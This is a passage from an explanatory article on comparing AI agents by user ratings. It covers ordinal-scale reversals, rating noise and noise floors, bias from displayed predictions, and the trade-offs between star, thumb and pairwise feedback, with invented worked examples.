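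By the same reasoning, on a five-star scale the better agent would have to be a full star ahead of its rival at every position when each agent's ratings are sorted from worst to best. The better agent could not have any one-star ratings, and its rival could not have any five-star ratings. An evaluator will hardly ever see this, and never with two agents of similar quality.

### Agents C and D

Researchers therefore usually assume that on some scale, each group's happiness follows a normal distribution. This assumption does little to settle which agent ranks higher, as an invented example with two new agents, C and D, shows. Both agents' utilities are normally distributed. C's have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while D's have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. C has the higher mean on this scale.

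Now stretch the scale with $g(u) = e^u$. If $u$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $e^u$ is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, so

$$\text{C: } e^{1.0 + 0.125} = 3.08 \qquad \text{D: } e^{0.8 + 0.72} = 4.57$$

D now leads, although no user has changed a rating. After exponentiation, the step from 2 to 3 is 2.7 times as large as the step from 1 to 2, and about 16% of D's dinners are worth more than 2, compared with 2% of C's. D also has more dinners worth less than zero, 25% compared with C's 2%, but the new scale shrinks the differences among them.

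This reversal could not happen if the variances were equal. The term $\sigma^2/2$ would then add the same amount to both exponents, and C would still rank higher. C would also rank higher under every other increasing function, because D's distribution would just be C's moved down by 0.2. If the variances differ at all, the two cumulative curves cross. For C and D they cross at 1.14, and D is more likely than C to exceed any level above that.

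A much milder stretch than $e^u$ is enough. With $g(u) = e^{cu}$, the two agents tie at

$$c = \frac{2(\mu_C - \mu_D)}{\sigma_D^2 - \sigma_C^2} = \frac{0.4}{1.19} = 0.34$$

On that scale, each unit is worth 1.4 times the unit below it. If the leading agent has the larger variance, $-e^{-cu}$, which stretches the bottom of the scale, reverses the ranking instead.

Statistical tests don't help much here because, as Bond and Lang point out, a test may fail to reject equal variances but can never establish that they are exactly equal. There is also little reason to expect equal variances when comparing agents. An assistant that sticks to reliable recipes and one that tries ambitious ones will differ in spread, and that may be the main difference between them. Star ratings can't show which scale is right for a given user, though gambles or questions about money could.

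### Nine findings about happiness

In a companion empirical paper, Bond and Lang applied this argument to nine well-known areas of happiness research. The distribution-free conditions failed in all of them. Malaysia came closest to being an exception, because none of its 1,300 respondents in the World Values Survey chose "not at all happy". Respondents in every other country used all four answers, so Malaysia still couldn't be ranked against any of them. Bond and Lang also rejected equal variances wherever they had the data to test for them.

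They then assumed normality and looked for an exponential stretch that would reverse each result. To show how extreme the stretches were, they compared the skew of the resulting happiness distributions with that of American incomes and wealth. The table covers seven of the nine areas, with marriage split by sex.

| Finding under the normal assumption | End of the scale to stretch | Skew needed to reverse it |
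|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than single men | Top | Less than US incomes |
| A point of unemployment hurts more than a point of inflation | Top | Less than US incomes |
| Vouchers to move to low-poverty areas made families happier | Top | Less than US incomes |
| Americans became less happy as the country grew richer | Bottom | Less than US incomes |
| Married people living with children are less happy than those without | Bottom | About the same as US wealth |
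| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | Bottom | More than US wealth |
| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | Top | Much more than US wealth |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom | Much more than US wealth |

The decline in women's relative happiness takes a lot of skew to reverse, but it stops being statistically significant with much less skew than incomes have. If happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, it is U-shaped in age in most of the European countries studied, with a low point in middle age. In Denmark, the U becomes a steady rise if the top of the scale is stretched and a steady fall if the bottom is. Nigeria ranks fifth of 59 countries under normality, first with the top stretched and last with the bottom stretched.

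These comparisons don't obviously make the reversals plausible, since there is no particular reason for happiness to be distributed like wealth. Bond and Lang call the comparisons reference points, not a guideline. Their stronger point is that nobody has shown the normal distribution to be more realistic than the skewed ones.

They also tested whether the groups in each comparison used the same thresholds, and rejected this every time. The test requires at least four answer categories. In years when they were disabled, for example, people seemed to need less satisfaction to choose one of the top two answers on a seven-point scale. Some of what looks like adaptation to disability may therefore be a change in reporting. Random assignment gives an evaluator some protection against this problem, but most of these surveys lacked it.

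### Relabelling the answers

In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply with a test that needs only the observed answers. They check whether renumbering the answer categories, while keeping the numbers in order, could reverse a result.

For two agents and five stars, let $F(k)$ be the share of an agent's ratings that are $k$ stars or lower, and let $s_k$ be the value of the step from $k$ to $k+1$ stars. The gap between the two averages is then

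$$\text{mean}_C - \text{mean}_D = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \left[F_D(k) - F_C(k)\right]$$

An ordinary average sets every $s_k$ to 1. If none of the four differences in brackets is negative, C has the higher average under every relabelling. If some are positive and some negative, a relabelling can put either agent ahead by making the steps that favour it large enough. Kaiser and Vendrik prove the equivalent result for regressions, where the effect of a variable such as income takes the place of the difference between agents.

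Kaiser and Vendrik apply the test to the American finding in the table. As income per head rose between 1973 and 2006, the share of people who were "very happy" fell. The share who were "not too happy" also fell, about half as fast. If the steps between answers are equal, average happiness fell. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". They think a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible. But even if the upper step were zero, the rise would not be statistically significant (p = 0.13).

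Bond and Lang did find a significant rise, on a scale where each unit was worth about 9.5 times the unit above it. The results differ mainly because Bond and Lang's model lets happiness change within an answer category, such as when people who still answer "very happy" are less happy than before. Kaiser and Vendrik object that nobody observes these changes and that their size comes from the model's assumed normal distribution. They call a reversal that depends on such changes "highly speculative" when relabelling alone can't produce it.

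This is a fair criticism, but assuming that two groups don't differ within categories is also speculative, and for agents that assumption is sometimes clearly false. With the invented user's thresholds, C's five-star dinners have an average utility of 1.76 and D's average 2.24, but relabelling has to give them all the same value. The bottom category has the same problem, so relabelling is a good test when two assistants' failures are about equally serious, but not when one of them occasionally makes somebody ill.

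### How unequal the steps really are

Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that people use response scales roughly linearly, which makes reversals that need very unequal steps implausible. In a large German panel survey, they found that reversing the effects of standard demographic variables was impossible or implausible in almost every case. They think departures from linearity are larger on scales with only three answers, which several of Bond and Lang's examples used.

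Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, suggests why people might use scales this way. Respondents want to be understood but can't confer on what a 7 means, so they look for the interpretation others are most likely to choose. Equal steps are the natural candidate because they are familiar from height, weight and income. Plant expects the same of ratings for films and products. This seems plausible for a survey, where people are trying to inform a researcher, but less so for an app, where some users may give five stars unless something went wrong and others may give one star to complain. The Alexa ratings described earlier clustered at one and five stars, which could reflect habits like these or who bothers to rate.

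Kaiser later worked with Anthony Lepinteur to measure the departure from equal steps, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. They define a cost that is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. It is the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest value this could have. They estimated the cost in four ways with 1,268 people in Britain, using scales from 0 to 10:

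- They told a random half of the participants to treat the steps of a life-satisfaction scale as equal and compared the two halves' answers (cost 0.105).
- They asked people to rate how tall they were and later asked for their height in feet and inches (0.111).
- They did the same with weight (0.151).
- They had people set sliders to show how they had spaced the answers on the scale (0.105), and 42% of these people reported equal steps.

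The four methods give different results for which steps are wider, so an evaluator can't use them to correct a score. But all four show only a mild departure from linearity, at least for these questions.

The paper then re-estimates results from 72 published papers on wellbeing. About 20% of the signs can be reversed by a relabelling that the measurements make plausible, and about 60% by some increasing relabelling. Studies that used natural experiments or similar outside variation were less prone to reversal, which is encouraging for an evaluator who assigns users to agents at random. Results significant at the 0.1% level were also very robust, but significance is a less useful guide to robustness when comparing agents, because with several million ratings, a gap of a hundredth of a star would be highly significant and a slight relabelling might still reverse it.

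The size of an effect was much less reliable than its sign. The estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income could change by a factor of ten under plausible relabellings. Even when an evaluator can safely say that a new version of an assistant is better than the old one, they may be unable to say that this update helped twice as much as the last.

None of the four measurements used star ratings of an agent, so an evaluator who assumes near-linearity would be relying on a finding from a different setting. The evaluator could easily repeat the experiment with instructions, though, by telling a random half of users to treat the steps between stars as equal and checking whether the distribution of ratings changes. A study by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, cited in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, suggests another check. It found that in Britain, Germany and Australia, the chance that people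 left a job, a partner or a home changed almost linearly with how satisfied they had said they were. For a cooking assistant, the evaluator could check whether each lost star adds a similar amount to the chance that a user gives it up. That pattern would support equal steps only if the chance of leaving is itself linear in utility.

### Response times

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, try to observe the distribution of happiness within a category, which Bond and Lang treat as unobservable. Their method relies on people answering faster when the answer is easy. Someone who is delighted says "happy" faster than someone who is barely content, so response time contains information about how far a person is from the threshold.

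Suppose a survey has two answers, "happy" and "unhappy". If, at every time $t$, the share of group A that has answered "happy" is at least as large as group B's, and the share that has answered "unhappy" is no larger, then for any level of happiness, the share of A above that level is at least as large as B's. This result doesn't require happiness to be normally distributed. The simplest version assumes that everyone has the same threshold for answering "happy" and the same relationship between distance from that threshold and response speed, but Liu and Netzer show that the result still holds under some kinds of variation in speed.

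Liu and Netzer tested the idea with about 8,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. After each question, participants refined their answer, for example from "rather happy" to "very happy" or "moderately happy". Those who chose the more extreme option had answered the original question faster on average. This held in all 28 comparisons and was significant at the 1% level in 25 of them. With two-answer questions, Liu and Netzer could use response times to rank the averages of every pair of groups they compared on risk attitudes and on satisfaction with work and social life. The results for overall happiness were mixed, and they often could not rank groups confidently on patience.

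With three answers, they couldn't rank any groups. A person in the middle category who moves away from one threshold moves towards the other, so how quickly they answer doesn't show where in the category they are. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) have since worked out more generally which properties of a hidden variable can be detected from response times.

This reply carries over to agents least well. It could work for a thumb up or down, but five stars have three middle categories. The signal is also weak. In Liu and Netzer's online appendix, whether someone chose the more extreme follow-up answer explains only about 0.5% of the variation in response times. Their participants answered a series of questions on a screen, and Liu and Netzer adjusted for individual speed using the time each person took to report their marital status. An agent's user may be busy with something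 else, such as draining pasta before rating a recipe. An agent could also affect the times directly, because users may reread a long answer before they judge it. An evaluator with many thousands of thumb ratings and a good baseline question could try the method, but for most evaluators the relabelling test is more practical.

### Testing a ranking before reporting it

The evaluator first compares the cumulative shares of the two agents' ratings. The table shows this comparison for C and D, using the same invented user without rating noise.

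| Rating | C: share at or below | D: share at or below | D minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0% | 3% | 3 points |
| 2 stars | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| 3 stars | 16% | 40% | 24 points |
| 4 stars | 84% | 72% | −12 points |

C averages 4.00 stars and D averages 3.71, but D has more five-star ratings, so some relabelling reverses their order. If the last column had no negative entries, the evaluator could report that no relabelling does this. A and B fail this check in the same way. Small differences can also be due to chance, so the evaluator should resample the ratings many times and see how often the signs in the last column change.

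When the signs differ, the evaluator needs to know how unequal the steps must be to reverse the result. One measure that is easy to explain keeps the first three steps equal and finds how large the top step must be for the agents to tie. The first three rows favour C by 41 points in total and the last favours D by 12, so the agents tie when the step from four to five stars is about 3.4 times as large as each of the others. Kaiser and Vendrik suggest a smoother pattern in which every step is the same multiple of the one below it. C and D tie when that multiple is about 2.5.

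Both figures fix the pattern of the steps in advance, and some other pattern might reverse the result with less inequality. The cost from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* allows a search over all of them. Let $d_k$ be the differences in the last column, written as decimals, and $\bar{d}$ their average. For five stars, the smallest cost that produces a tie is

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k d_k\right|}{\sqrt{12 \sum_k (d_k - \bar{d})^2}}$$

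provided that none of the resulting steps is negative; if one is, the evaluator has to search numerically. The numerator is just the gap in average stars. For C and D the cost is 0.31, with steps of 1.17, 0.74, 0.33 and 1.76.

The measured costs of 0.105 to 0.151 come from eleven-point scales. The same smooth curve has a cost about 1.7 times as high on a five-point scale, so the upper end of the range is roughly 0.25 here. C would still lead, but a relabelling with that cost could shrink its lead from 0.29 stars to about 0.05.

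This calculation still treats all five-star dinners as equally good. If utilities are normally distributed, D overtakes C once each unit is worth more than 1.4 times the one below, and star steps that grow at that rate have a cost of only 0.21, which is within the plausible range. So whether C's lead is robust depends on how good D's best dinners are. The evaluator could investigate this by asking users who gave five stars to compare the dinner with others they remember. If one agent might do serious harm, the evaluator should also find out why users gave it one-star ratings.

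Stretching the scale never changes the order of two medians, but medians can't rank C and D, which both have a median of four stars. A median also doesn't depend on how bad the worst dinners are, so an agent that poisons one user in ten could have the same median as one that poisons nobody.

For C and D, the evaluator might report that C leads by 0.29 stars, that the order reverses if the top step is worth more than 3.4 times each of the others, and that the smallest cost of a reversal is 0.31. The evaluator should also state the assumption behind these figures, which is that the two agents' dinners are equally good within each star level.

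## Measuring rating noise and the limit it sets on scores

The comparison of C and D assumed that a user would always give the same dinner the same rating, but some users would give it four stars on Monday and three or five on Friday. This rating noise adds little random error to an average of many thousands of ratings. It matters a lot when the score measures how well an agent predicts individual ratings, because even an agent that knew a user's tastes perfectly couldn't predict on which days the user would rate more generously.

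### Asking the same users twice

To measure the noise, an evaluator asks users to rate items they have already rated, without showing them their earlier ratings. A user's two ratings of an item are

$$r_1 = \mu + \varepsilon_1 \qquad r_2 = \mu + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $\mu$ is the user's expected rating of the item, meaning the average over many imagined occasions. The errors average zero and have variance $\sigma_R^2$. Subtracting one rating from the other removes $\mu$, and if the errors are independent,

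$$\text{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = 2\sigma_R^2$$

Half the variance of the differences therefore estimates the noise variance. If the differences have a variance of 0.72, the estimated noise variance is 0.36, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 stars. This figure is an average over users and items. Because of the thresholds, the invented user's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 stars at a utility of 0 but only 0.3 at a utility of 3, where nearly every rating is a five.

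The errors aren't independent if users remember their first rating and repeat it. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the variance of the differences halves, and the evaluator would estimate the noise at 0.42 stars instead of 0.6. A longer wait lets users forget, but it also gives their tastes time to change. If expected ratings shift between the two occasions with a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, the estimate with independent errors rises to 0.66.

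A third rating can separate noise from changing tastes. Let $c_{12}$, $c_{23}$ and $c_{13}$ be the correlations between the three rounds of ratings. If noise is independent and equally large in each round, and tastes in the third round depend on those in the first only through the second, the share of the variance that isn't noise is

$$\frac{c_{12} \, c_{23}}{c_{13}}$$

With correlations of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.65 between the three rounds of ratings, noise makes up 20% of the variance. The first two rounds alone would suggest 28%. The method doesn't correct for users' memory of their earlier ratings, which can still make them look more consistent than they are.

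Dinners are awkward to re-rate because the user has to judge the meal from memory or cook the recipe again, and the second attempt may turn out differently. A chatbot's answer is easier to re-rate because the user can read the same text again.

### The noise floor

Recommender researchers often score predictions by their root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. If an agent predicts $f$ for an item, the expected squared gap is

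$$E\left[(f - r)^2\right] = (f - \mu)^2 + \sigma_R^2$$

The cross term disappears because the noise in a new rating has nothing to do with the prediction. Let $e$ be the agent's true error, the root-mean-square gap between its predictions and the users' expected ratings. With many ratings, its score is then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{e^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

A perfect agent has $e = 0$, so it scores $\sigma_R$. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) derives this noise floor, or "magic barrier", in the same way.

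With rating noise of 0.6 stars, an agent with a true error of 0.3 scores 0.67 and one with a true error of 0.4 scores 0.72, so the noise halves the gap between them. The same improvement changes the score less as agents get more accurate. Cutting the true error from 1.1 to 1.0 lowers the score by 0.087, but cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.024.

Said and Bellogín write an agent's score as the floor plus an error due to the model. This second part is smaller than the agent's true error, because the squares of the floor and the true error add up to the squared score. For the better of these two agents, the second part is 0.07 and the true error is 0.3. An evaluator can find the true error by subtracting the squared floor from the squared score and taking the square root.

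An agent that reached the floor would predict expected ratings perfectly, but it might still not know what users value. If a user is too polite to give anything below four stars, their ratings are easy to predict but contain little information about how the dinners went.

### Whether noise can reverse the order

If both agents are scored against the same ratings, noise adds the same amount to each agent's expected squared error. The better agent therefore still has the lower expected squared error, however large the noise is.

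This guarantee fails if each agent's score comes from different items. An assistant that recommends unusual dishes may get less consistent ratings than one that sticks to familiar ones. With a true error of 0.3 and noise of 0.7, it would score 0.76, worse than the 0.72 of an assistant with a true error of 0.4 and noise of 0.6.

Other measures of error don't offer the same guarantee. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) notes that the best prediction under mean absolute error is the median rating, not the expected one. If a user gives a dish five stars 60% of the time and three stars otherwise, the expected rating is 4.2 and the median is 5. An agent that predicts 4.2 has a mean absolute error of 0.96, while one that predicts 5 has an error of 0.80. Under root-mean-square error, predicting 4.2 is better, with an error of 0.98 compared with 1.26 for predicting 5.

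Even on the same ratings, a small sample can put two agents in the wrong order. If their predictions of an item miss the expected rating by $a$ and $b$, the difference between their squared errors is

$$(a - \varepsilon)^2 - (b - \varepsilon)^2 = a^2 - b^2 - 2\varepsilon(a - b)$$

The last term averages zero but can outweigh the others in a small sample. For the two agents with true errors of 0.3 and 0.4, if their errors are unrelated, the worse agent would get the better score about 12% of the time with 100 ratings and 1% of the time with 400. Agents that make similar mistakes are easier to compare, because $a - b$ is small and most of the noise cancels.

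### Early measurements with film ratings

Most of the early measurements come from film recommenders. In 1995, Hill and colleagues compared ratings that 22 people gave six weeks apart. In 2004, Herlocker and colleagues noticed that well-tuned algorithms all had similar average errors, around 0.73 stars, and wondered whether natural variability in ratings was preventing further progress. They called this possible limit the magic barrier. In *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*, Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues (2021) complain that later researchers missed the point. They think Herlocker and colleagues wanted new measures of quality, such as how well a system explains its recommendations, while later work mostly tried to calculate the barrier for the old measures.

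Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver ran a larger experiment in 2009, in which 118 people rated a selection of films from the Netflix Prize data in three trials. The root-mean-square difference between trials ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars. If the errors were independent, the noise in a single rating was that difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Al Jurdi and colleagues report that people were more consistent at the ends of the scale than in the middle, as the threshold model would predict. They also report that people were more consistent when films likely to get similar ratings appeared together, and when they rated films in quick succession. An evaluator should therefore collect repeats under the same conditions as the original ratings, or the floor may not apply to the originals.

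In *Users and Noise*, Said, Jain and colleagues (2012) ran the experiment on Moviepilot, a commercial site where people rated films from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In the spring of 2011, 306 users re-rated films chosen at random from those they had already rated. Each had to rate at least 20 films and could skip any film, which may have excluded some of the least certain judgments. The study produced 6,299 pairs of ratings. Al Jurdi and colleagues give the resulting floor as 0.61 points, while the site's own predictions had an error of about 1.8.

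It's unclear how much noise 0.61 represents, because published descriptions of the calculation differ. Said and Bellogín divide the squared deviations from a user's average by the number of ratings, two, when an unbiased estimate would divide by one. This halves the noise variance, so the true figure would be 0.86. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Bellogín, Said and de Vries, 2014) instead gives a formula that uses the whole squared difference between the ratings, which doubles the variance, so the true figure would be 0.43. Either way, noise explains less than a quarter of the squared error of the site's predictions.

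Bellogín and colleagues also tried to predict a user's consistency without asking them to rate anything twice. They reasoned that someone who gives similar ratings to films of the same genre has settled tastes, and measured how much each user's ratings varied within a category. In the Moviepilot data, users whose ratings varied less by this measure tended to be more consistent when they rated the same film again. The best version of the measure had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the individual noise floor. But the standard deviation of all of a user's ratings, ignoring categories, did almost as well, at −0.43. The measure may therefore mainly pick out people who use little of the scale, such as someone who gives every film a seven, whose ratings are perfectly consistent but contain almost no information about which films they prefer.

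They then split users into a more coherent and a less coherent half. On MovieLens, the same recommender had an error of 0.97 stars for the first half and 1.20 for the second. This doesn't show that the second half's ratings are noisier, because ratings that vary less are easier to predict even when noise is equal. The coherence measure could help an evaluator decide which users to investigate, but it can't replace re-rating.

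### Noise and the Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize was a competition to predict film ratings with the lowest root-mean-square error. Netflix didn't collect repeated ratings, so Jasberg and Sizov had 67 people watch ten trailers and rate them in five rounds. Five of the trailers were distractors meant to make earlier ratings harder to remember. For the other five, people gave the same rating in every round in about 35% of cases, used two different ratings in about half, and used three or more in the rest.

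The reported floor in this experiment is 0.733 stars, but it averages over only the 213 person-trailer combinations whose ratings varied. Including the other 122, which have zero variance, lowers the floor to 0.58 stars. The calculation also divides the squared deviations by five, where an unbiased estimate would divide by four. Correcting both problems gives a floor of 0.65 stars.

To estimate a floor for the Netflix Prize, Jasberg and Sizov gave each of its 2.8 million test ratings a noise variance drawn at random from a distribution based on their experiment. The estimated floor was 0.669, compared with a winning score of 0.857. They conclude that the score could still have improved by about 20%. By the formula for the floor, noise would account for about 61% of the winner's squared error, and its true error would be 0.54 stars. These numbers depend heavily on whether Netflix subscribers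 rating films were about as inconsistent as the experiment's 67 participants rating trailers, which nobody has measured.

In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), Jasberg and Sizov ask how often the leaderboard would change if everyone rated the films again. They treat each team's score as a random quantity with a standard deviation of 0.0006 (the paper calls this a variance, but the results only make sense if it is a standard deviation). They find a 24% chance that third and fourth place are in the wrong order. For ninth to twelfth place, the chances are between 41% and 50%, and they suggest that teams might have made the top ten by chance.

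This overstates the problem because Jasberg and Sizov treat the two scores in each comparison as independent, although every team predicted the same ratings. If users were unusually erratic, all the scores would get worse together, so the gap between two scores is much less noisy than the scores themselves. For example, if two teams' predictions typically differed by 0.1 stars, noise of 0.67 stars would give the gap a standard deviation of about 0.00005, compared with 0.00085 in Jasberg and Sizov's calculation. Their 24% corresponds to a gap of about 0.0006, which would be more than ten standard deviations. Even a gap of 0.0001, the smallest that four decimal places can show, would be about two standard deviations.

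So the order near the top was probably not due to rating noise, though a viewer would hardly notice such small differences. Al Jurdi and colleagues say Netflix never used the winning algorithm because it had realised that lower error doesn't always mean better recommendations.

### Predictions that users can see

A re-rating experiment measures only errors that change from one occasion to the next, so it misses anything that pushes both ratings in the same direction, such as a predicted rating shown on the screen. Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested the effect of displayed predictions in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) by asking MovieLens users to re-rate films they had rated before. When the site displayed a prediction, users tended to move their ratings towards it.

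Showing users an agent's predictions before they rate can make the agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose users move a quarter of the way from their own expected rating to the displayed prediction. An agent with a true error of 0.4 appears to have an error of 0.3, and with noise of 0.6 it scores 0.67 instead of 0.72. A second agent with a true error of 0.35, whose predictions users didn't see and whose errors are unrelated to the first agent's, would score 0.70 on the same ratings. The less accurate agent gets the better, lower score because its predictions influenced the ratings. Neither collecting more ratings nor subtracting the noise floor would correct this.

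The best protection is to hide predictions until the user has rated the item. If the product has to display them, the evaluator can hide them from a random sample of users and score both agents on that sample.

### Human and model judges

The same questions arise when people judge a chatbot's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person can give quite different scores to nearly identical exchanges. An agent trained to predict such scores also has a noise floor, as does a language model used as a judge in place of people.

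When annotators choose between two answers, the floor on error becomes a ceiling on accuracy. Imagine that annotators who see the same pair twice make the same choice 80% of the time. If they pick the answer they really prefer with probability $q$ on every pair, independently each time, then

$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2 = 0.8$$

and $q$ is 0.89. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a single human choice only 89% of the time, and a judge that agrees 85% of the time is much better than it looks. But the ceiling could be lower. If annotators are certain about 60% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest, they also repeat themselves 80% of the time, and no judge can agree with them more than 80% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs more than two choices on at least some pairs.

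A model judge needs a different kind of repeat test. If the software always selects the model's most probable answer, the judge will give nearly the same score each time it scores the same input, even if that score is wrong. For example, a judge that adds half a star to every long answer will add it on every repeat. The evaluator should also change things that ought not to affect the score, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of two answers, and measure how much the scores change.

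Averaging repeated runs of a model judge reduces only the random part of its error. If the errors that stay the same across runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars and the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the total error of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.58. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.51, and no number of runs can reduce it below 0.5.

### How many repeats to collect

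If the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every pair of ratings, its standard deviation estimated from $n$ pairs has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 10% for 50 pairs and 5% for 200. Jasberg and Sizov found that the noise variances in their experiment were unequal and roughly followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. With noise distributed that way, an evaluator would need about 500 pairs to reach a 5% error.

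Rating many items twice gives a better estimate of average noise than rating a few items many times, and spreading the items over many users improves the estimate further. A third rating is worth collecting from a smaller group, after a longer gap, to check for changes in taste.

The evaluator should choose at random which ratings to repeat. In *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, a patent application from the telecoms company Telefónica, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2011) choose repeats selectively because their aim is to clean the data that a recommender learns from. Since users won't re-rate everything, they ask again about the ratings where a correction would help most, which turned out to be the extreme ones, even though moderate ratings are less consistent. They also suggest asking the least consistent users. Repeats chosen this way would give a biased estimate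 of the noise in the whole test set.

The closer an agent's score is to the floor, the more precise the floor needs to be. A floor of 0.60 estimated from 200 pairs has a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.66, even with equal noise, so the true error of the agent that scores 0.67 could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.40. With 2,000 pairs, the range for its true error narrows to between 0.26 and 0.34. An inaccurate floor affects the order of the two agents less, because it moves both estimates of true error in the same direction.

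The evaluator might report that the agents score 0.67 and 0.72 against a floor of 0.60, with estimated true errors of 0.30 and 0.40, and give the range for each figure. The report should also include how long users waited between ratings, how many of those asked for a second rating gave one, and whether they could see a prediction when they rated again.

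## Choosing between stars, thumbs, comparisons and strength of preference

Instead of stars, an evaluator can collect a thumb up or down, which takes less effort to give. They can also ask for a comparison, where the user picks the better of two answers, or for strength of preference, where the user also says how much better it is. A strict user and a lenient one with the same tastes may give the same answer different stars, but they will pick the same winner in a comparison. However, comparisons can't show whether either answer was good, because a user who dislikes both can only pick the less bad one.

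### Ranking many items from thumbs

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) calculates how much information thumbs lose when nobody knows the users' thresholds. In its model, every item has a fixed score between 0 and 1 that all users agree on. Each user has a single threshold and gives a thumbs up, without noise, to exactly the items that score above it. Users arrive one at a time, and the platform chooses which items to ask each of them about.

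A user can separate two items only if the user's threshold lies between the items' scores. The first user splits the items into a liked group and a disliked group, and each later user splits at most one group in two. As the groups shrink, fewer users have a threshold that splits one. A perfect ranking takes an infinite number of users on average, however few items there are. The expected number of users needed to separate two items is inversely proportional to the gap between their scores, and tiny gaps are common enough to make the average infinite.

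Villemaud and colleagues therefore ask for a near-perfect ranking, in which only a few items may be out of place. This takes on the order of $n^2$ users for $n$ items, whereas sorting them takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, that is about a million users versus ten thousand comparisons. Each user also has to answer several questions, because the platform must find their threshold before it can learn anything new from them.

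Most of the answers needed to recover an exact order from thumbs go toward correcting the last small errors. If scores and thresholds have the same distribution, the formulas in the paper imply that 1,000 users would determine the order of 1,000 items fairly well. The two most different rankings that fit their answers would disagree by about 1.3 places per item. With 10,000 users, the disagreement falls to about 0.2 places. So thumbs don't need many more answers than comparisons do to produce a rough order.

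Thumbs cost more if the thresholds are in the wrong place. Let $f_X$ be the density of item scores, $f_Y$ the density of thresholds and $Y$ the threshold of a random user. For a given accuracy, the number of users needed is proportional to

$$E\left[\left(\frac{f_X(Y)}{f_Y(Y)}\right)^2\right]$$

which is 1 when the two distributions match and larger when they don't. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 but every item scores above 0.9, it is 10, because nine users in ten like everything and their answers reveal nothing.

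With $k$ rating levels instead of two, the number of users needed falls by a factor of $k-1$, so a five-star scale would need about 250,000 users instead of a million. This assumes that each user's four thresholds are independent. They probably aren't, since someone who rarely gives five stars may well be reluctant to give four.

The figure for comparisons is also optimistic, because it holds only if nobody ever picks the worse item. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies people whose judgments contain random error. The ranking must be correct except between items whose utilities differ by less than $\varepsilon$. The number of answers needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many answers.

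They also show that asking people to rank a whole set reveals more than asking only for their favourite, and that the difference depends on how often the least popular item wins. Suppose users see answers from ten assistants, and the two weakest each win 1% of the time. Only about 20 of 1,000 choices of a favourite would help to order those two, while 1,000 full rankings would include 1,000 comparisons between them. However, ranking ten answers takes a lot of effort.

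### Comparing two agents

Comparing two agents is simpler than ranking a thousand items, and the noise in real ratings makes averages more informative than they are in Villemaud and colleagues' model. In an invented example, one agent's dinners are worth 1.9 and the other's 2.1, every judgment has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and all users share the same thresholds. The table shows how many answers the evaluator needs, over both agents, before the expected gap is twice its standard error.

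| Question | Answers needed | Dinners judged |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb, with the threshold at 0 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Thumb, with the threshold at 2 | 630 | 630 |
| Five stars, with the usual invented thresholds | 630 | 630 |
| Comparison | 310 | 620 |
| Strength of preference on seven levels | 210 | 420 |

A comparison gives about as much information as two star ratings here, but the user has to judge two dinners, so per dinner it is no more informative than stars or a well-placed thumb. Comparisons have the advantage of cancelling out differences between users, which the table leaves out. If leniency varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.5 and each user rates only one agent, the well-placed thumb needs about 780 answers. The comparison still needs 310, because a user's leniency, like a bad mood, affects both dinners equally.

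Whether a comparison is practical depends on the product. Someone can read two chatbot answers side by side in a minute, but comparing two recipes properly means cooking both.

The thumbs question with the badly placed threshold needs five times as many answers as the one with the well-placed threshold. Villemaud and colleagues describe a 2019 paper in which Garg and Johari look for the best yes-or-no question to ask everyone, assuming that all users respond to quality in the same way, apart from noise. For example, asking whether an essay is "better than average" sets a different threshold from asking whether it is better than good.

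An evaluator who doesn't know in advance how good the agents are could randomly assign each user one of several yes-or-no questions, some setting a higher bar than others. Answering would still be easy, and together the answers would cover several thresholds. The evaluator should compare the agents separately on each question, since a yes means more when the bar is higher.

### What finer scales add

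Adding levels to a scale gives the evaluator more information only if the method of combining answers uses the extra detail. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 39 crowdworkers in Thailand, who each answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. One question asked how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of different generations at holiday gatherings.

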